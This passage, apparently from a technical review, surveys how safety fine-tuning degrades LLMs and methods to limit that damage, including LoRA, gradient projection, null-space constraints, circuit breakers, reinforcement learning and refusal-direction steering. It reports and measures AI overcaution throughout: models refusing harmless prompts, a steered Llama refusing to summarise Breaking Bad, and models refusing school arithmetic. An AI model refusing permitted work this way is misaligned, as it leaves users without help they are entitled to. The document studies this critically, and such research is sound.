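The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model whose refusals were used to select the hard prompts will look worse than one whose refusals were not. Cui and colleagues tested the models through public interfaces and added no system prompt. For commercial models, the rates may therefore include over-refusal caused by any external classifier the company was running.

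Developers also report over-refusal in documents such as the system cards that accompany new models. The refusal rate can remain high even after a real improvement. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 refused fewer harmless requests than earlier Claude models. OR-Bench shows the same improvement, but also shows that Claude 3 refused far more of these requests than most competing models did.

A more recent outside test found over-refusal rising again in one field. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three versions of Claude Opus on 141 prompts about biological research. Its main measure is Youden's J:

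$$J = \text{share of dual-use prompts refused} - \text{share of harmless prompts refused}$$

Dual-use prompts ask for information with both legitimate and dangerous applications. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 performed about equally well, but $J$ was about 65% lower for Opus 4.7. The refusal rate on dual-use prompts was already at its maximum and did not change, so the whole decline came from additional refusals of harmless prompts. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses every dual-use prompt and 40% of harmless ones, so $J = 1 - 0.40 = 0.60$. If $J$ then fell by 65% to 0.21 in the same way, the model would be refusing 79% of harmless prompts.

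*RefusalBench* attributes the change to a stricter safety policy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a policy acts through the model's weights or a separate classifier, and only changes to the weights count as part of the alignment tax of fine-tuning. Developers tend to be especially cautious about biology, so the result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 refuses ordinary requests. Neither test covers the newest models of late 2026.

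### From refusal to safe completion

A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions complied with harmful requests more often than they gave answers rated harmful, so some answers were both compliant and safe.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completion training, which evaluates the model's answer rather than the user's request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. For example, o3 gave exact specifications for a circuit to ignite fireworks material when the request sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when slightly different wording made the request sound malicious.

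The training has two stages. For the SFT stage, OpenAI shows a reasoning model each request together with the relevant safety policy. The model then answers in full, gives only general guidance that the policy allows, or refuses with a reason and some alternatives. Another model removes unsafe answers, and OpenAI fine-tunes on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text left out of the request. The main change comes in the reinforcement learning stage, where the reward for a response is

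$$r = h \times s$$

Here the reward is the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a bare refusal scores $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.6, and full instructions for something dangerous get 0 because $s = 0$. The reward therefore encourages the most helpful answer that is still safe, but it also allows some trading of safety for helpfulness. A slightly unsafe answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.8$ would get 0.8, more than the safe overview, so the method depends on a safety score that falls sharply for real violations.

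Training the model to give a general answer instead of a refusal could reduce the harm from over-refusal, even if the model misjudges harmless requests as often as before, because a general answer is more useful than none.

OpenAI compared the two targets by testing two models that differed only in their safety training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. That last gain is less impressive because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice 2, so a model that learns to add advice gains a point almost automatically.

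The human reviews are better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgement instead of this scale. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking also did better than o3 on safety and helpfulness, but those models differ in many other ways.

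The safe-completion model gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activity slightly more often than the refusal-trained model did. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably less severe. Across the whole test, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers did tend to be less harmful.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The prompts were all safety-related, so the results don't show whether safe completions reduce the losses in mathematics or instruction following that refusal training can cause. They also don't isolate the effect of SFT, because both training stages changed. Other researchers have pursued the same aim. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a steering method that keeps refusals but adds explanations and safe alternatives.

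### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ the total number, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ the accuracy and average confidence in the group. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, its ECE is 30 points.

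*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared pretrained models with the versions their developers released after instruction and alignment training. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, released | ECE, pretrained | ECE, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 2 | 64 |
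| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 4 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 6 | 45 |

Accuracy changed by less than 2 points, but the calibration error became very large. On GPQA, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. A developer who measured only accuracy would have found almost no alignment tax.

These results use the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options. Users more often see the confidence that the model states in words, which can change differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured both in three pairs of models on three tests. The error in the probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, but the error in stated confidence fell in six. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of questions correctly before and after training, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, so it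 went from badly underconfident to somewhat overconfident.

Both studies compare the start and end of a process that can include SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so they can't assign the damage to one stage. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, explain how preference training could cause it. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A calibrated model would give the preferred response 70% of their combined probability. But if the data record only one verdict for the pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model's preference becomes more extreme. The tendency to favour one option heavily then carries over to multiple-choice questions, including those the model gets wrong. The preference-trained models in their experiments had calibration errors of 14 to 20 points.

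SFT can improve or worsen calibration, depending on its data and duration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that SFT on ordinary tasks changed how well confidence scores tracked the quality of answers, sometimes considerably from one pass through the data to the next. Xiao and colleagues reduced the calibration error of their preference-trained models to between 2 and 7 points with further supervised training on questions with known answers, in some cases adding a calibration term.

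None of these experiments isolates the effect of safety data. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests might raise its confidence on chemistry questions, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

### Answers that become more alike

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released a copy after each training stage, which let the researchers measure each stage separately. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

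| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, a reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both versions, but the size of the loss depended on the data. The Think model learned from reasoning written by only two other models, while the Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources. The Instruct model's SFT also started from the Think model after SFT, which had only 38% of the original variety left. It raised that to 62%, so supervised training can also restore variety. DPO then removed more variety from the Instruct model, which had more left, than from the Think model.

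Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of instruction following. In creative writing, the finished models' stories were 63% less varied, yet a judging model preferred them to the pretrained model's stories more than 97% of the time. This training therefore helps a person who wants one good story, but it may hurt someone who wants ten different ideas. The Think model's loss was especially large, at 78%, on prompts about contested topics, where a narrow range of answers could leave out reasonable views.

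This was general training. The experiment by Janiak and colleagues comes closer to safety training, because their preference data included harmful requests with safe and unsafe responses. Every preference method they tested except ORPO, which keeps a supervised term in its loss, made answers less varied in meaning than those of the starting SFT model. But the starting model had received no safety data, and the preference data also included ordinary instructions, so the drop in variety could come from the method, the safety examples or the other examples. A cleaner test would fine-tune one model on refusals alone and compare the variety of its answers to harmless prompts before and after.

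## Training methods that confine the weight change

Developers can reduce the alignment tax without adding a gate by restricting how safety training changes the weights. They can take smaller steps, limit the number of directions in which each weight matrix moves, or remove from each step the part that would affect other abilities. These methods are meant to keep the change small where it would do damage, but the finished model uses the same weights for every input, so none of them can guarantee an unchanged answer to a harmless request.

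### Smaller training steps

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and it can matter more than any special method. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 3 or 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 worked medical calculations. The table compares two learning rates, one five times the other, by average accuracy on the medical test and on general tests of instruction following, arithmetic and programming.

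| Method | Medical, lower rate | General, lower rate | Medical, higher rate | General, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Token reweighting | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

With ordinary SFT, the higher learning rate raised the medical test score by 2.4 points and lowered scores on the general tests by 31 points. Lin, Wang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting used learning rates at least that high.

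Their theory fixes the improvement $\Delta$ that training must achieve on the new task and bounds the loss on text the model already handles well:

$$\text{loss on general text} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so a low learning rate may reduce the damage without removing it. The refusal experiment by Sun and colleagues is consistent with this, since their models still lost 7 and 10 points on IFEval after full fine-tuning at the lower of the two rates in the table.

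Both constants depend heavily on tokens that the model finds improbable, because those tokens cause the largest updates. Token reweighting reduces their influence. It multiplies each token's loss by

$$w_t = p_t^{1/\tau}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's current probability for the token and $\tau$ is the median token loss in the batch. With $\tau = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.0001, which the method raises to a set minimum. As the model learns, improbable tokens become more probable and their weights rise. At the higher learning rate, reweighting saved 12 points of general ability for 1.7 points of medical accuracy. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from masking the most surprising tokens.

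These methods may work poorly for refusal training. A model that nearly always complies with a harmful request assigns a very low probability to the opening tokens of a refusal, and Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mostly on those tokens. Reweighting would therefore suppress the part of the example that the model most needs to learn. Lin, Wang and colleagues used medical and shopping data, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

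### General examples and averaged weights

Sun and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 10,000 refusals. In the table, the tax is the average loss over their six ability tests, and a higher StrongReject score means more resistance to jailbreaks. OGPSA is their own gradient-projection method.

| Training | Qwen, StrongReject | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, tax | Llama, StrongReject | Llama, IFEval | Llama, tax |
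|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.83 | 64.33 | – | 56.59 | 67.28 | – |
| Full SFT | 90.48 | 57.30 | 3.3 | 97.27 | 57.12 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then weight averaging | 66.65 | 61.74 | 1.5 | 77.34 | 63.96 | 0.6 |
| SFT with general data | 70.38 | 53.42 | 4.9 | 71.38 | 58.60 | 2.8 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.54 | 51.39 | 4.5 | 96.62 | 51.20 | 3.7 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.37 | 63.03 | 1.2 | 94.81 | 60.26 | 0.6 |

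Weight averaging mixes the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \beta\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

This method needs no extra training, and a developer can try many values of $\beta$ with little compute. For Qwen, it kept 48% of the gain on StrongReject and 45% of the tax, so it did little more than undo half of the safety training. The result was better for Llama, with 51% of the gain and 27% of the tax kept, although the remaining tax was only about half a point lower than half of the original tax.

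In their 2023 study of the RLHF tax, Lin, Lin and colleagues found that averaging gave the best trade-off among the methods they compared, and they improved it by choosing a separate mixing ratio for each group of layers. Averaging did less well in the medical experiment. When applied after training at the higher rate, it gave 40.1 on the medical test and 64.4 on the general tests, and ordinary SFT at the lower rate beat it on both.

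Mixing general examples into the safety data, often called replay, gave the worst results in the comparison by Sun and colleagues. The tax rose in both models, and much of the safety gain disappeared. Llama refused 14.4% of the toxic WildChat messages, slightly fewer than before any safety training. Ordinary answers are much longer than refusals, so adding 10,000 general examples increased the training text from about 4 million to 25 million tokens, which may have left the refusals with too little influence.

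The general examples also lowered Qwen's GPQA score, which stayed at 34.18 after training on refusals alone but fell to 23.57 when they were added. Other models had written the answers in these examples, and *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* links such losses to text to which the model assigns low probability. Replay might work better with answers written by the model being trained.

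### Low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning on refusals changes a model in many more directions than refusal seems to need. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured this with the stable rank of the weight change,

$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the change along its separate directions and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. A change that one direction dominates has a stable rank near 1, and a change spread evenly over 50 directions has a stable rank of 50. They fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on DirectRefusal, the dataset behind the largest losses in *Safety Tax*. In most layers the stable rank was between about 40 and 100. Earlier work had found that one or a few directions control refusal, so they suspected that the surplus directions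 were what damaged reasoning.

LoRA removes the surplus by design. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^{\top}$, and a matrix with the activation $h$ as its input produces

$$W'h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

up to a fixed scaling factor. Each matrix can add only one vector, $b$, in an amount that depends on how far $h$ points along $a$. If training finds an $a$ that responds to harmful requests and little else, the change almost vanishes on a mathematics problem. LoRA does not force training to find such an $a$, but it leaves little room for anything else.

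Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes and rank-1 LoRA for ten, testing each model after every pass. LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while keeping their mathematics, science and programming scores close to those of the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower in programming and the 8-billion-parameter model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

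They compared ranks only on the 14-billion-parameter model, where rank 1 did at least as well as higher ranks. The best trade-off came from changing only the matrix that expands the activation inside each layer's feed-forward block. Changing this matrix in just the 16 middle layers worked almost as well as changing it in all 48.

These results make a strong case that refusal training need not damage reasoning, but they cover only part of the alignment tax. The safety tests used harmful requests without jailbreaks and did not include over-refusal. The training data, DirectRefusal, contains no harmless requests. After similar training, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model became far too cautious without losing accuracy in mathematics, so the same problem could have gone unnoticed here.

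LoRA did not protect the ordinary instruction-following models that Sun and colleagues tested. Qwen scored 51.39 on IFEval after LoRA and 57.30 after full fine-tuning, and Llama's score was also about 6 points lower after LoRA. But the LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred times the rate for full fine-tuning. That may have been too high, even though LoRA usually needs a higher rate. In the medical experiment, for example, LoRA reached only 18.1% on the new task at the same low rate as ordinary SFT, which reached 53.4%.

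LoRA's rank limits how many directions a weight change can use, but it doesn't limit how far the weights can move along them. When Sun and colleagues used LoRA for SFT followed by DPO, IFEval scores fell to 29.39 for Qwen and 16.82 for Llama, compared with 51.94 and 43.25 after full fine-tuning. With DPO alone, Llama scored much higher on IFEval with LoRA (58.99) than with full fine-tuning (41.22), but it also gained less resistance to jailbreaks.

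### Why low rank might protect reasoning more

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory predicts this kind of difference. They represent the original ability and the safety task as two linear maps that act on separate sets of input directions. During safety training, the directions that the original ability uses carry only faint noise, which is unrelated to the right answer. Any nonzero weight on those directions would turn the noise into error, so full fine-tuning eventually sets those weights to zero, and the model completely forgets the original ability while learning the safety task perfectly.

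LoRA can change only $r$ directions. It first spends them on the safety task, which needs $r_s$, and uses any that remain to erase parts of the original ability. The resulting loss on that ability is at most about

$$C \times \frac{r - r_s}{D}$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that has forgotten the ability entirely, and $D$ is the stable rank of the original map. With one surplus direction, an ability with $D = 118.5$ loses at most 0.8% of $C$, while an ability with $D = 1.2$ can lose 83%. They used both values of $D$ in simulations, which agreed with the prediction.

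On this account, LoRA protects reasoning because reasoning is complex and spreads over many directions. Instruction following is presumably simpler, so each extra direction does more damage. In a test of this explanation on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and general ability.

The theory has two gaps. First, $D$ was not measured for either ability in a real model, and Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct is much smaller than the three reasoning models, so its size could explain the result. Second, the formula predicts almost no loss at rank 1 for any ability, because a safety task needs at least one direction and leaves no surplus. The formula therefore would not explain a poor result at rank 1, which could have another cause, such as a task that one direction cannot represent or too high a learning rate.

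### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection directly targets the interference between safety training and other abilities. During SFT, Sun and colleagues' method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), uses two small reference sets: 200 ordinary requests with good answers and 200 factual questions with correct answers.

1. Every 30 steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch from each reference set.
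2. Turn the two gradients into unit vectors at right angles to each other, and make these the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient $g$ and subtract the part that lies in the plane of those two vectors: $\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top}g)$.
4. Move the weights against $\tilde g$ instead of $g$.

In the two-weight example, the harmful request has coordinates $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the harmless one $(1, 0)$. If the harmless request supplies the reference direction, then $U^{\top}g = 0.6$ (ignoring signs), and subtracting $0.6 \times (1, 0)$ leaves a step of $(0, 0.8)$. This raises the harmful request's output by 0.64 and does not change the harmless request's output. Making the step 1.56 times as long gives $(0, 1.25)$, the weight change that gradient descent on the harmful request could not reach.

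To first order, the projected step doesn't change the loss on either reference set, and no other direction with that property improves safety faster. This guarantee holds only for one small step and covers only two directions out of billions.

OGPSA worked well for Qwen. Qwen's IFEval score was 64.33 before training, 57.30 after ordinary SFT and 63.03 after OGPSA. With OGPSA, its SimpleQA score rose slightly from 3.33 to 3.61, and its StrongReject score was 87.37, only 3 points below ordinary SFT. Llama also kept almost all of its safety gain, but recovered only 3 of the 10 points it had lost on IFEval. The reference sets gave little protection on AdvGLUE, where Qwen lost 8 points with ordinary SFT and nearly as many with OGPSA.

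The method also helped with DPO, which had degraded Llama far more than SFT had. With projection, Llama's IFEval score after DPO rose from 41.22 to 63.77, though its StrongReject score fell from 97.66 to 85.89. Small differences again deserve little weight, since the paper lists Qwen's HHH score after SFT with OGPSA as 89.97 in one place and 87.07 in others.

Sun and colleagues then varied the reference data for Qwen's SFT. The factual questions alone gave 62.85 on IFEval and 3.70 on SimpleQA, about as good as both sets together. The ordinary requests alone gave 58.04 and 1.16, barely better than no projection. Replacing both sets with 200 school mathematics problems gave 60.63 and 3.44. These problems contain no facts of the kind SimpleQA tests, so a reference gradient can protect performance outside its own subject. It may partly preserve the model's tendency to attempt an answer, which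 strongly affects SimpleQA scores.

Updating the reference directions during training was essential. When the team computed them only once, at the start, the IFEval score fell to 58.04 and the SimpleQA score to 1.02. The gradients evidently change enough within about 235 steps to make the first estimate nearly useless, which is the kind of drift that Springer and colleagues analysed.

This updating lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes without projection to 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, though SFT with general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. The team used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so they didn't test over-refusal. Neither reference set was designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Chen and colleagues found that refusal gradients overlap more with those requests than with plainly harmless ones. OGPSA may therefore do little for people who make such requests, who are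 the most likely to be refused by mistake.

### Leaving activations on ordinary text unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use activations instead of reference gradients. They call the method NSPO. Suppose the columns of a matrix $K$ are the activations that enter a weight matrix $W$ when the model reads general text. A change $\Delta$ that satisfies $\Delta K = 0$ has no effect on that text:

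$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

To find such changes, they compute $KK^{\top}$, which has the same null space and is much smaller than $K$ when the text is long. They keep the directions that the activations hardly use and collect them in a matrix $\hat U$. Before each update, they multiply the gradient by $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$, which removes everything outside those directions. (Jain and colleagues' null space concerned the outputs of a matrix, whereas this one concerns its inputs.)

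The guarantee is stronger than OGPSA's. If every trained matrix satisfies the condition exactly, the model's output on the sampled text stays the same however many steps training takes, so the projection never goes out of date. But the guarantee covers only the sampled text and activations that lie in the same directions. Real activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Niu and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strong the activations are in that direction, is at most 0.0005. More varied general text leaves fewer unused directions for safety training.

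NSPO uses reinforcement learning. Niu and colleagues leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, arguing that it pulls the model back towards unsafe answers. They report almost no loss on seven tests of general ability after training on 40% of the PKU-SafeRLHF safety data and no general examples.

*SAVeR²* projects gradients more selectively. OGPSA subtracts the overlap with its reference gradients whether it would harm general ability or help it. *SAVeR²* subtracts it only when the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$:

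$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

If the inner product is positive, the minimum is zero and the safety gradient is unchanged. The remaining damage to reasoning is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would move the weights about the same distance but halve the bound, which is another reason to use small steps.

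Switching off this projection lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 93.06 to 90.60 on MATH-500 (about 12 problems) and from 33.73 to 32.53 on LiveCodeBench (about 2 problems). Even with projection, the model scored 6 points lower on LiveCodeBench than it had before safety training, or about 10 problems. The paper says the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, which is true of the average score for two of the three smaller models but not of every test.

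### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers train the model to lose its train of thought when it starts to produce something harmful. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activation on a text $x$ and $h_\theta(x)$ the activation of the model in training. The loss has two parts:

$$L = c_1 \max\big(0, \cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}), h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\big) + c_2\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert$$

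The first term of the circuit-breaker loss pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and reaches zero when they are at right angles to it. The second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. During training, the emphasis shifts from the first term towards the second. This method doesn't teach the model to imitate a refusal, so when the circuit breaker works, the model may produce nonsense instead of a polite explanation.

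Like NSPO, the method is meant to preserve activations on harmless text. It uses a penalty, however, so training can still change those activations somewhat if that produces a larger effect on harmful text.

Zou and colleagues reported only a small loss of general ability. But the second term preserves the model's behavior only on text that resembles the harmless training examples, so testing a different model or using different tests could reveal damage that the original tests missed.

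### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because it strengthens answers that the model wrote itself, instead of pulling the model towards answers that someone else chose. In their account, forgetting depends mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task move from its original ones, measured by KL divergence, and reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model.

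The formula Lee and colleagues derived for safety data illustrates the argument. If a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one 0, reinforcement learning raises the probability of safe answers roughly in proportion to how often the model already gives them. This moves the model towards $p^{+}$, the purely safe distribution closest to the original model. SFT on another model's refusals moves it further from the original.

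This advantage depends on the reward and on training length. A reward for a particular style, or a long run, can move the model well past $p^{+}$. InstructGPT's scores fell further after PPO than after SFT on most of its worst-affected tests. The model must also give some safe answers at the start, because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that never appears. *SAVeR²* begins with SFT on 100 examples, partly to stabilize the later training.

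*SAVeR²* includes two reinforcement learning baselines, PPO and GRPO, that use a single reward for safe responses. GRPO compares several answers to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table compares PPO and GRPO with SFT on the STAR-1 dataset. The loss is the drop in average general ability, and the safety score is the average of eight measures.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | STAR-1, loss | PPO, loss | GRPO, loss | STAR-1, safety | PPO, safety | GRPO, safety |
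|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 82.1 |

Reinforcement learning caused smaller losses in all six comparisons, but the difference was under 1 point for the two smaller models. It was large only for the 14-billion-parameter model, where reinforcement learning also produced a less safe model. A larger model wrote the STAR-1 examples, so unfamiliar data could account for some of the gap. The full *SAVeR²* method had even smaller losses, or gains, but it also trains on reasoning problems and projects gradients, so its results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

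Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, made a closer comparison by using the same 5,000 prompts for SFT and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The prompts were 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that might provoke a refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems. In the table, the XSTest column shows helpfulness on harmless prompts, and all scores are averages over three runs.

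| Model and training | StrongReject | XSTest | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B, before | 57.83 | 90.40 | 81.00 | 70.00 |
| After SFT | 73.48 | 80.00 | 81.90 | 63.33 |
| After DAPO | 96.81 | 78.00 | 82.20 | 66.67 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-14B, before | 68.69 | 96.00 | 86.40 | 86.67 |
| After SFT | 85.43 | 90.00 | 89.60 | 83.33 |
| After DAPO | 99.04 | 96.80 | 88.80 | 86.67 |

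Reinforcement learning made both models much safer than SFT did, with about the same mathematics scores. On AIME, the two methods differ by a single question for each model. Mathematics made up 60% of the prompts, so neither method had much opportunity to cause forgetting there, and the study didn't test abilities missing from the training data. The study therefore supports using reinforcement learning to get more safety for a similar alignment tax, but it is only slight evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

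Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent over-refusal either. The 8-billion-parameter model became less helpful on harmless prompts after DAPO, as it did after SFT. In *SAVeR²*, the 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless prompts before training. It refused 48% after reinforcement learning that included no harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, compared with 35% after STAR-1. Adding such prompts and rewarding useful answers to them reduced the rate to 22%, but the average safety score also fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

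Peng and colleagues largely avoided the problem by starting the model's thinking on some prompts with flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning was harmful if the request was harmful and overcautious if the request was harmless, and the model received a high reward only if it recovered. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.68 on StrongReject and 91.87 on XSTest. It was slightly more helpful on harmless prompts than before any safety training, and its AIME score stayed at 70.00.

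## Steering activations only when a condition is met

Activation steering doesn't change the model's weights, and a developer can withhold it from harmless requests. How much it reduces general ability then depends mostly on the gate, the rule that decides when to steer. In published tests, some gates hardly reduced general ability, while a well-known one made the model refuse nearly every mathematics problem.

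### Extracting a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one direction from a model's activations suppressed its refusals of harmful requests, and that adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. To extract such a direction, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, ran 720 harmful requests through each model and sorted them by whether the model refused or complied. At each layer they recorded the activation of the prompt's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole request. They then computed

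$$r = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{h \in D_r} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{h \in D_c} h$$

where $D_r$ contains the activations from refused requests and $D_c$ those from requests the model answered.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common. Suppose the average activation is $(3, 5)$ for refused requests and $(3, 1)$ for answered ones. Then $r = (0, 4)$, and the first coordinate, which might represent that the subject is a crime, is zero. Because both groups consist of harmful requests, $r$ mainly reflects the model's tendency to refuse. Other teams subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction that also reflects how harmful the request is.

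### Steering every input

The simplest defence adds $\lambda r$ to the activations for every request. Sheng and colleagues tested it on three models. In the table, the jailbreak column shows the average share of attacks that failed across seven jailbreak methods, and the XSTest column shows the share of harmless questions the model answered. AlpacaEval compares the model's answers with those of the unmodified model, so the unmodified model scores 50%. The mathematics scores come from 100 questions per test.

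| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest | AlpacaEval | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.4 → 100 | 92.4 → 4.0 | 50.0 → 10.4 | 45 → 37 | 81 → 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.6 → 100 | 97.2 → 71.6 | 50.0 → 4.5 | 67 → 2 | 96 → 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 24.7 → 99.4 | 82.0 → 6.0 | 50.0 → 3.5 | 44 → 0 | 79 → 0 |

Steering stopped almost every jailbreak, but it also made the models nearly useless. Llama answered only 10 of the 250 harmless XSTest questions, down from 231, and refused to summarise the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*. Qwen still answered most XSTest questions but could no longer do school arithmetic. The XSTest judge counts any attempt at an answer, however poor, as compliance, so the vector may have garbled Qwen's answers more often than it made it refuse.

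A smaller $\lambda$ does less damage but also stops fewer attacks. Some methods change the vector instead. Surgical, for example, removes the part associated with mistaken refusals, then adds the rest to the activations on every input. When Sheng and colleagues tested it, Qwen's GSM8K score still fell from 96 to 66.

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland et al., 2024) introduces KL-then-steer, which first fine-tunes the model on harmless requests until its next-token probabilities with the vector added are close to those of the original model without it. The developer then adds the vector to every input. The new weights roughly cancel the vector's effect on harmless requests, but the vector still encourages refusal of harmful requests, which the training left out. The best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks compared with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and scored almost as well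 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation. Because the method depends on fine-tuning, it probably preserves the model's behavior only on harmless requests that resemble the training examples.

### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a method that applies a behaviour vector $v$, which causes refusal, only when a prompt passes an explicit check. The check uses a condition vector $c$ that helps to recognise harmful prompts.

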